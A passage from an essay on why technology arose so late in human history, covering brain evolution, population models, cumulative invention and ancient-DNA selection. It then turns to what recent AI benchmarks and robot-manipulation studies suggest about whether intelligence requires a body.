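In *The sapient paradox*, the psychologist Merlin Donald (2009) considers two reasons the apparent delay might not be puzzling. One is that the ice age prevented farming, so people could not have started much sooner. The other is that there was no real delay, because people were inventing boats, painting, sculpture and navigation in the meantime. Donald takes both seriously but thinks the sharp acceleration about 10,000 years ago still needs explaining.

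Katja Grace raised a similar question about particular inventions. *People in general are stupid in all domains, even now* (2018), a MetaFilter discussion of her essay, gives the dates that puzzled her: people had behaved in modern ways for about 50,000 years, but rope is only 28,000 years old, the wheel about 6,000 and writing about 5,000. These dates are for the earliest surviving evidence, and rope rarely survives because it rots. Archaeologists have since found a scrap of twisted cord at least 40,000 years old at a Neanderthal site in France.

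In *Why everything might have taken so long*, Grace lists possible explanations for the delay, including a lack of spare wealth to support inventors, and crude solutions that worked well enough to remove the need for better ones. She also suggests that inventing anything is much harder than it looks, and asks whether readers have ever tried to make rope from scratch. A commenter on MetaFilter adds that inventors may have kept their methods secret, so that many inventions died with their families.

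### Whether the brain changed late

A late improvement in the brain is the explanation for the delay that would matter most for AI. The paleoanthropologist Richard Klein argued that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganized the human brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. His hypothesis predicts that art, ornaments and rapid innovation appeared rather suddenly after that date, and that earlier people behaved differently from us even though they looked like us.

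In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued instead that people in Africa had developed modern behavior gradually, over more than 200,000 years. If so, signs of it should appear at different dates in different places, and many should be much older than 50,000 years. The finds at Blombos fit this account better than they fit Klein's date. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* reports a similar pattern in the fossils, with modern features of the skull appearing in different combinations in different parts of the continent.

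Supporters of a sudden change can answer that most of the early signs are weak. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* argues that blades, ground pigment, shellfish gathering and long-distance exchange show complex thinking but not symbolic thinking, which came as a leap. *The mystery of language evolution* relies more on the pace of invention, which shows no sign of continual improvement until very recently. The beads and engravings at Blombos are harder to explain as purely practical, so the leap, if there was one, probably came more than 70,000 years ago.

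Moving the change back to about 100,000 years ago would account for Blombos and for the language capacity all living people share. But *The acheulean handaxe* points out that the signs of modern behavior disappear between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and return later, at different times. Knowledge can easily come and go like this, but a better brain wouldn't unless the groups that had it died out.

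Skulls offer some independent evidence. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) studied internal casts of 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. Brains 300,000 years ago were already as large as today's, but longer and lower. They gradually became rounder and reached their present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

That range is wide largely because of which skulls survive. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls are between 120,000 and 115,000 years old and the next oldest is 36,000, so the sample misses most of the crucial period. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently*, also overstates the finding, since casts of the inside of a skull are "mute about internal brain organization", as one of the researchers acknowledges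 in Springer Nature Communities' *The evolution of modern human brain organization*.

Even if the rounder brain did work better, it was complete by 35,000 years ago at the latest, more than 20,000 years before anyone farmed. A late change in the brain could therefore explain only part of the delay.

### Population size and contact

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that how much a society can know depends on how many people it has. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most fall short, but a few do better by luck or insight, and a larger population has more chances of producing such a person. If N people try to learn, then on average:

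Change in skill per generation = β(0.577 + ln N) − α

Here α measures how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β measures how much learners vary. Skill improves if the population is large enough to make this positive, and decays if it isn't. The population needed depends on how hard the skill is to copy compared with how much learners vary. These values of α are illustrative:

| Difficulty of copying (α) | People needed to keep the skill |
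|---|---|
| 5β | About 80 |
| 7β | About 620 |
| 9β | About 4,600 |
| 11β | About 34,000 |

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. It had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. According to the table, a population that size could keep a skill with a difficulty of 7β but would slowly lose one with a difficulty of 9β. Henrich thought this was why the islanders had stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and why their tools were so much simpler than those on the mainland.

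Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model in 2009 to groups that exchange members. In this version, contact between small groups can have the same effect as a single large population. According to Cognition and Culture's *Article for December* (2016), they wanted to explain why modern behavior appeared at different times in different regions. Using genetic estimates of past populations, they calculated that Europe at the start of its period of cave art and finely made tools had about the same population density as sub-Saharan Africa when such behavior first appeared there. This explanation requires no change in the brain, and it predicts that skills disappear when populations shrink or lose contact, as they seem to have done after Blombos.

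Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticized both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, arguing that the link between population and culture holds only under implausible conditions. The assumption that everyone copies the best expert is important, because if children learned only from their own parents, the ln N would vanish from the formula and population size would not affect average skill.

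The archaeological evidence is also in dispute. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (Vaesen et al., 2016) found no data showing that modern behavior emerged while populations were growing, and argued that the Tasmanian record contradicts the models. Tasmanians may have stopped catching fish and making bone tools because their needs changed rather than because they forgot how, and archaeologists would find the same absence in either case.

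Studies of recent societies give mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more tools and more complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts tool complexity better than population density does. It also quotes a review in which more than two thirds of the tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

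Even a strong correlation between population size and technology would not show that population growth came first, because inventions also allow populations to grow. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* makes this criticism of models that hold population constant while people adopt something like farming. Small groups probably did sometimes lose skills because they were isolated, but the case that population size explains the whole delay is weak.

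### Inventions that depend on one another

Many inventions are useless without others. Grace gives the example of chariots, which need roads. Coinage depended on a long series of earlier developments. Renfrew explains that people first needed settled households with property worth exchanging, then standard weights, metalworking and an agreement that gold was valuable. Coins appeared in the Aegean only in the sixth century BC, about 9,000 years after the first villages.

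If each new invention combines two old ones, a long delay could be followed by rapid change even if people's abilities stayed the same. Suppose a small, fixed fraction of the possible pairs yields something useful each century. Ten inventions make 45 pairs, but a hundred make 4,950. If going from 10 inventions to 20 took 100,000 years, going from 100 to 200 would take about 10,000, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 only about 1,000.

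*Greater than the sum of its parts* adds population to this idea. In its model, groups invent things separately, then meet and combine their inventions. Some combinations let the land support more people, who invent more. Small differences in population therefore have disproportionately large effects on the number of inventions.

If accumulation was the main cause, we would expect invention to speed up over the whole period, starting before our species existed. The record broadly fits this pattern. Nicholas Longrich dates the first clear acceleration to about 500,000 years ago, when spear points, fire-making, axes, beads and bows began to appear. He thinks people made many key inventions only once and then shared them, which would also make contact between groups important.

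We would also expect long gaps between later stages. Eurozine's *The use and uselessness of agricultural revolutions* mentions that several thousand years separated the first settled farmers in the Near East from the first city-states there. It took nearly 6,000 more years for industry to develop.

Accumulation alone doesn't explain why farming began at similar times on continents that had no contact. A shared trigger such as climate explains this better, though it may have worked only because people everywhere had already accumulated enough. *Homo methodologicus and the origin of science and civilisation* combines the two kinds of explanation. It lists human senses, reasoning and social learning as older preconditions of civilization, and a suitable climate and denser populations as the last to arrive, about 11,000 years ago.

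### Natural selection in the last 10,000 years

Renfrew's view that our genes have hardly changed since people left Africa now needs qualifying. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, 2026) studied DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the last 18,000 years. Migration can change how common a genetic variant is, just as selection can, so they tested whether the date when someone lived helped to predict the variant's frequency after allowing for how closely everyone was related. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% probable, whereas no earlier study of ancient DNA had reported more than 21.

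They also combined many variants into scores that predict traits in people today. The average score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations over 10,000 years. The scores for years of schooling and household income rose by 0.63 and 1.12. Nearly all of these increases happened before about 2,000 years ago.

This may look like evidence for a very late cognitive change, but there are several reasons for caution:

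- Nobody took intelligence tests or went to school for most of the period, so selection must have acted on something else.
- Many of the same variants go with lower body fat and a lower risk of diabetes, so the advantage may have had nothing to do with thinking.
- Schooling depends on cognitive and non-cognitive traits, and the scores for both showed signs of selection.
- Variants associated with brain volume showed no trend.

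The scores are also imperfect. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at UC Davis, argues that genetic predictions of schooling partly reflect childhood wealth and other environmental factors. Akbari and colleagues checked the schooling result using the variants' effects measured in East Asia and within families. Both checks supported selection on those variants, though the family evidence was much weaker. Neither check shows how the variants affected Bronze Age farmers.

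The change would be modest even at face value. If a score accounts for 10% of the variation in test results today, which is near the upper end for such scores, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score predicts test results about 0.23 standard deviations higher, or 3.5 IQ points. Variants that the score misses could make the true change larger or smaller.

The dates also fit poorly with the idea that this selection caused civilization. People in the Near East were farming before the 10,000-year period began, and industry came long after the trend had faded. The data cover only one part of the world, but people in China and the Americas also developed farms and cities. Selection on immunity became stronger in the Bronze Age, probably because people had new diets and lived in larger groups, closer to animals. The other changes may also have resulted from a new way of life.

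### Whether the delay hides a hard step

The timing of hard steps is a separate reason to doubt that anything extremely improbable happened in this period. If five hard steps occurred in 5.5 billion years, the chance that a given 300,000-year interval contains one is 5 × 300,000 / 5.5 billion, or about 0.03%. With twelve hard steps, it is still less than 0.1%. If civilization had required another hard step after *Homo sapiens* appeared, a typical successful planet would have had people for hundreds of millions of years before that step occurred. A delay or a missing condition therefore very probably held humans back.

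This assumes that a species like ours would have survived the wait. Mammal species typically last about a million years. If large-brained hominins nearly always died out within that time, and only a very rare stroke of luck could lead them to civilization first, about 30% of the lucky species would succeed in their first 300,000 years. Our own dates would then be unremarkable. Each species would in effect get a single trial, and the date of a success would not indicate how unlikely that success had been.

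Like farming, cities and writing had several separate origins, which Renfrew places in Mesopotamia, China and Mesoamerica. So none of these steps can have needed extraordinary luck once people had spread around the world. If a very improbable change in the brain was needed, it must have happened earlier, in the ancestors all these people shared.

### What the delay implies about AI

The delay shows that human-level minds aren't enough to produce technology quickly, but not that such minds were easy to evolve, because whatever luck it took to produce a large human brain came before the delay began.

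The delay also does little to explain why civilizations are rare. If species like ours face a constant risk of extinction and last a million years on average, 74% of them would survive a delay of 300,000 years, but only 5% would survive a delay of three million. Humans may have been unusually quick, but a delay as long as ours wouldn't by itself make civilizations much rarer than species with minds like ours.

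If the bottleneck was accumulated culture, it is unclear whether that counts as a cognitive bottleneck. The ability to learn from other people is cognitive by any reasonable definition, and evolving it may have been difficult. But a person can learn how to smelt copper without a better brain. Writing and numerals fall in between. Donald calls such inventions "cognitive tools", and they count as cognitive steps because they are better ways of thinking. But people invented writing several times, so it can't have been a hard step for humans.

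An AI trained on human records starts with much of this accumulation. Its training data already contain numerals, algebra and the scientific method, so it doesn't have to wait for someone to invent them. It also avoids the problem in Henrich's model, because a digital copy of a trained system loses nothing. This makes α zero for whatever the system has learned, and even a very small number of copies can preserve a difficult skill. However, written records leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as how hard to strike a flint.

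Starting with human culture could also hide a weakness in an AI. Donald discusses Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols that people had made, and suggests that our primate ancestors may have been able to use symbols long before they could invent any. An AI might similarly reason well with inherited concepts but be unable to develop comparable ones. To find out, we would have to test it on problems that its training data don't show how to solve.

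## What AI systems and robots show about minds without bodies

AI systems without hands can already prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams. Some researchers still doubt that a machine can reach human-level intelligence without learning how the physical world responds to actions. If learning this takes a body, a machine might need hands to develop that intelligence, as well as to build things.

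### The embodiment objection

The idea that a thinking machine needs a body is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls Alan Turing's 1948 view that the sure way to build an intelligent machine was to take a whole man and try to replace all his parts with machinery. The machine would then have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing concluded that this approach was too hard with the technology of his day.

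A later version of the objection concerns language. A system trained only on text might learn that people call lead heavy, but it would have encountered the word "heavy" only among other words. It is unclear how the word could mean anything to such a system, a difficulty known as the symbol grounding problem. Brooks says everyone expected machines to need experience of the world for this reason. Large language models nevertheless became fluent with "none of the long expected grounding in experience in the real world", which he admits made his head spin. He now argues mainly that robots need a sense of touch to use their hands well, not that a machine needs hands to think.

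Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is more skeptical about thinking. He expects language models to become even more useful for writing code, but says "it's not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports him saying in October 2026 that these models lack a reliable understanding of physical cause and effect, and that robots still struggle with household tasks a ten-year-old can do without training. His company is building "world models", which predict how the world will change in response to an action.

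LeCun's argument doesn't require the machine to have a body. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris that even the largest chatbot, trained on everything written online, knows less about the world than a child who has only watched it. Watching doesn't require hands, and a machine could learn the effects of many actions from videos of people performing them. If LeCun is right, engineers still have a serious cognitive problem to solve, but they might solve it by training machines on video.

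If a mind needs a body, systems without one should do badly at exploring unfamiliar environments and predicting what objects will do, and recent tests cover both abilities.

### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based computer games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. On September 3, Buntz (2026) reported two very different scores on them for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

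The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
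|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. Memory was therefore a large part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

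The Standard harness is the right one for comparing models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol scored 7.8% with that harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many people use. The adapter score is more relevant to the embodiment objection, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago.

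ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. So a system with no body can learn by acting, without needing an enormous number of attempts.

This is good evidence against the view that learning through action requires a physical body. It is weaker evidence about the physical world, because the games are abstract and have fixed rules. ARC Prize says that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

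### Predicting a chain reaction

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tested physical reasoning more directly. It showed 30 models still pictures of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and rows of dominoes, with several people standing or lying in the way. Each model had to predict who would die if someone pushed a ball. A physics simulator supplied the correct answers.

The pictures come in pairs that differ in one small detail that decides whether one person survives. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and a stone counterweight sits on the other. When the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, the seesaw tips and its spikes hit the person below. When it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures in every pair is right 50% of the time about the person whose survival differs.

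The best models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, were right about the deciding person in 75% of the pictures. They predicted everyone's fate correctly in 60% and 62%, respectively. Four Claude models were right about the deciding person in 57 to 61% of the pictures, barely better than guessing.

To find the reason, Ferrara then gave three Claude models the exact coordinates of every object as text. They improved by at most six percentage points, so misreading the picture explains little of the failure. When he wrote out the deciding calculation with the quantities it needed, the leading models correctly identified the deciding person 80 to 92% of the time. The models could usually describe a plausible chain of events but couldn't calculate the number that decided the outcome.

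It's hard to say whether a body would help with this. Someone who has played on a seesaw knows that the heavier side goes down, but she may not see at a glance that a quarter of a square makes the difference. Ferrara didn't test people, although he cites studies in which people beat vision models at predicting similar scenes from video. He also ran the models without tools, so they couldn't write their own simulations. The gap has been shrinking even though the models haven't been given bodies. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about the deciding person in 59% of the pictures, compared with 75% for its successors.

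### What the training data supply

All these models learned from text and images made by people with hands. Recipes, repair manuals and physics textbooks describe what happens when someone lifts, drops or pushes things, so a model can learn a great deal about weight without lifting anything. Photographs also depend on physical action, because someone had to build the camera and point it at something.

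The success of these systems therefore shows that an engineer can skip hands when a civilization's records are available, but not that evolution could have done so, because our ancestors had no such records to learn from. Studies of people born without hands have a similar limitation, since those people inherited brains that evolved in ancestors with hands.

Unfamiliar games reduce this problem but don't remove it. A model can't look up the rules of a game it has never seen, but it may have learned from human records how to explore, form a hypothesis and test it.

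Engineers have borrowed from evolved bodies as well as from human culture. Brooks notes that speech recognition starts with signal processing designed to keep what a human listener needs to understand speech. Many systems that process images use a type of network that Kunihiko Fukushima based on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Cats don't have hands, so at least some of what engineers borrowed evolved independently of manipulation.

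A cleaner test would be to train a system only on material with no trace of human handiwork, such as sound and video from fixed cameras in a forest or on a reef. If the system learned to reason well, that would be much better evidence that hands aren't needed to develop intelligence. Engineers would still have designed the learning method, so the result wouldn't show how likely evolution was to produce one.

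### How well robots handle objects

Success rates in robotics depend so much on the task that a single figure means little. These results all come from physical robots. A policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements.

| Test | Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 12 tabletop tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 with AMP1 | 96% |
| Apple, 12 tabletop tasks | FLUX 3 Action | 45% |
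| Apple, 12 tabletop tasks | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 28% |
| *X-World*, six tasks | X-World | 82% |
| *X-World*, six tasks | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 45% |
| *Foresight*, arranging objects | SmolVLA | 65% |
| *Foresight*, arranging objects | π<sub>0.5</sub> | 22% |
| *Foresight*, picking up three toys | GR00T N1.5 | 48% |
| *Foresight*, a precise task with Lego | ACT | 8% |

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple, 2026), *X-World* (2026) and *Foresight* (2026) report success rates from 22% to 45% for the same 2025 policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>.

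The Apple result is the most relevant to the embodiment objection. FLUX and π<sub>0.5</sub> are specialist policies that learned from demonstrations on robots. Bagherieh and colleagues instead let Claude, a general model, look through cameras, write code and command a robot arm directly, with no demonstrations and no ready-made skills for grasping or placing. Claude succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 49 for FLUX and 30 for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

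The comparison slightly favors Claude, because Claude could clear the error and continue when a collision stopped the arm, while the same kind of error ended the trial for the other two. Without this advantage, Claude still succeeded in 94 trials.

Claude also improvised when a bottle was out of reach, using a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards the arm and then grasping the cap. Bagherieh and colleagues compare this with how New Caledonian crows choose sticks long enough to reach food. Like a crow's beak, the arm's gripper has only two parts that close on an object. Brooks says such grippers date back to the 1960s.

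On 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35% of the time, while the newer Opus 5.5 succeeded 83% of the time with the same system. For these tasks at least, much of the apparent lack of dexterity was due to a lack of intelligence. The gripper became more of an obstacle as the models improved. In 101 of Opus 5.5's 206 failures, the object had a shape or weight that defeated a standard grasp.

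### Physical work still needs something like a hand

Even if a machine can think without hands, it needs hands or some substitute to do physical work, which limits how much of the economy AI can reach. Current robots are also slow. The Apple arm averaged 280 seconds when it succeeded, including 211 seconds waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues call the approach "not yet practical", though they expect it to get faster.

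Brooks thinks the larger problem is touch. In an experiment he describes, a woman picked a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anesthetized, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Engineers have long had good ways to record and replay sound and images, but they have nothing comparable for touch. Brooks therefore considers it "probably dumb" to expect robots to learn dexterity from video alone. He calls the idea that humanoid robots will match human manual skill within decades "pure fantasy thinking", and expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

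The Apple results don't refute Brooks, because the tasks involved things like cubes, cups and bowls on a table, which a robot can handle by sight. Brooks has harder jobs in mind, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. But the results count against assuming that better robots must wait for better hands, since a better model greatly improved what a simple gripper could do.

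Practice may help too. On 42 simulated tasks with two robot arms, Opus 5.5 succeeded 26% of the time at first. After up to 48 practice attempts per task, from which it kept notes and code, it succeeded 84% of the time. Bagherieh and colleagues repeated the practice five times for each task and reported the best run, so a single round of practice would probably lead to somewhat worse results.

An AI without hands is in a much better position to develop technology than a clever dolphin, because it already has electricity and computers, and it can design machines and ask people to build them. Poor dexterity could slow its effect on construction or nursing while barely slowing its effect on programming and mathematics.

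### How much the evolutionary argument still matters

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, the human brain was the only known example of general intelligence, so estimates of how hard AI would be to build depended heavily on how lucky evolution had been. We can now also look at the AI systems and robots that engineers have built.

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how this reduces the weight of the older evidence. Take the hypothesis that the brain needed extraordinary luck that engineers won't be able to reproduce for centuries. Suppose that AI's current abilities would be ten times as likely if the hypothesis were false as if it were true.

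| Chance of the hypothesis, judging by evolution alone | Chance after seeing today's AI |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 29% |

Two people who started 60 percentage points apart are now within 27 points of each other. If the evidence from AI is stronger than this, their interpretations of natural history will matter even less. LeCun would presumably say the evidence is weaker, because he thinks present systems are on the wrong path.

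Evolution is still useful evidence about abilities that AI lacks, and this evidence is fairly encouraging. If LeCun is right, the main thing missing is an understanding of the physical world like that of a child or an animal. Crows, elephants and octopuses all have some of this understanding, so convergent evolution suggests that it isn't extremely hard to reach. Evolution leaves the most doubt about how hard it is to reach the abilities that only humans have developed fully, such as language and mathematics, but AI has done best at these.

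The history of evolution also remains our main evidence about how often intelligence and technology arise on other planets. We can infer little about that from the success of AI, because engineers may be able to build directly what evolution produces only by luck.
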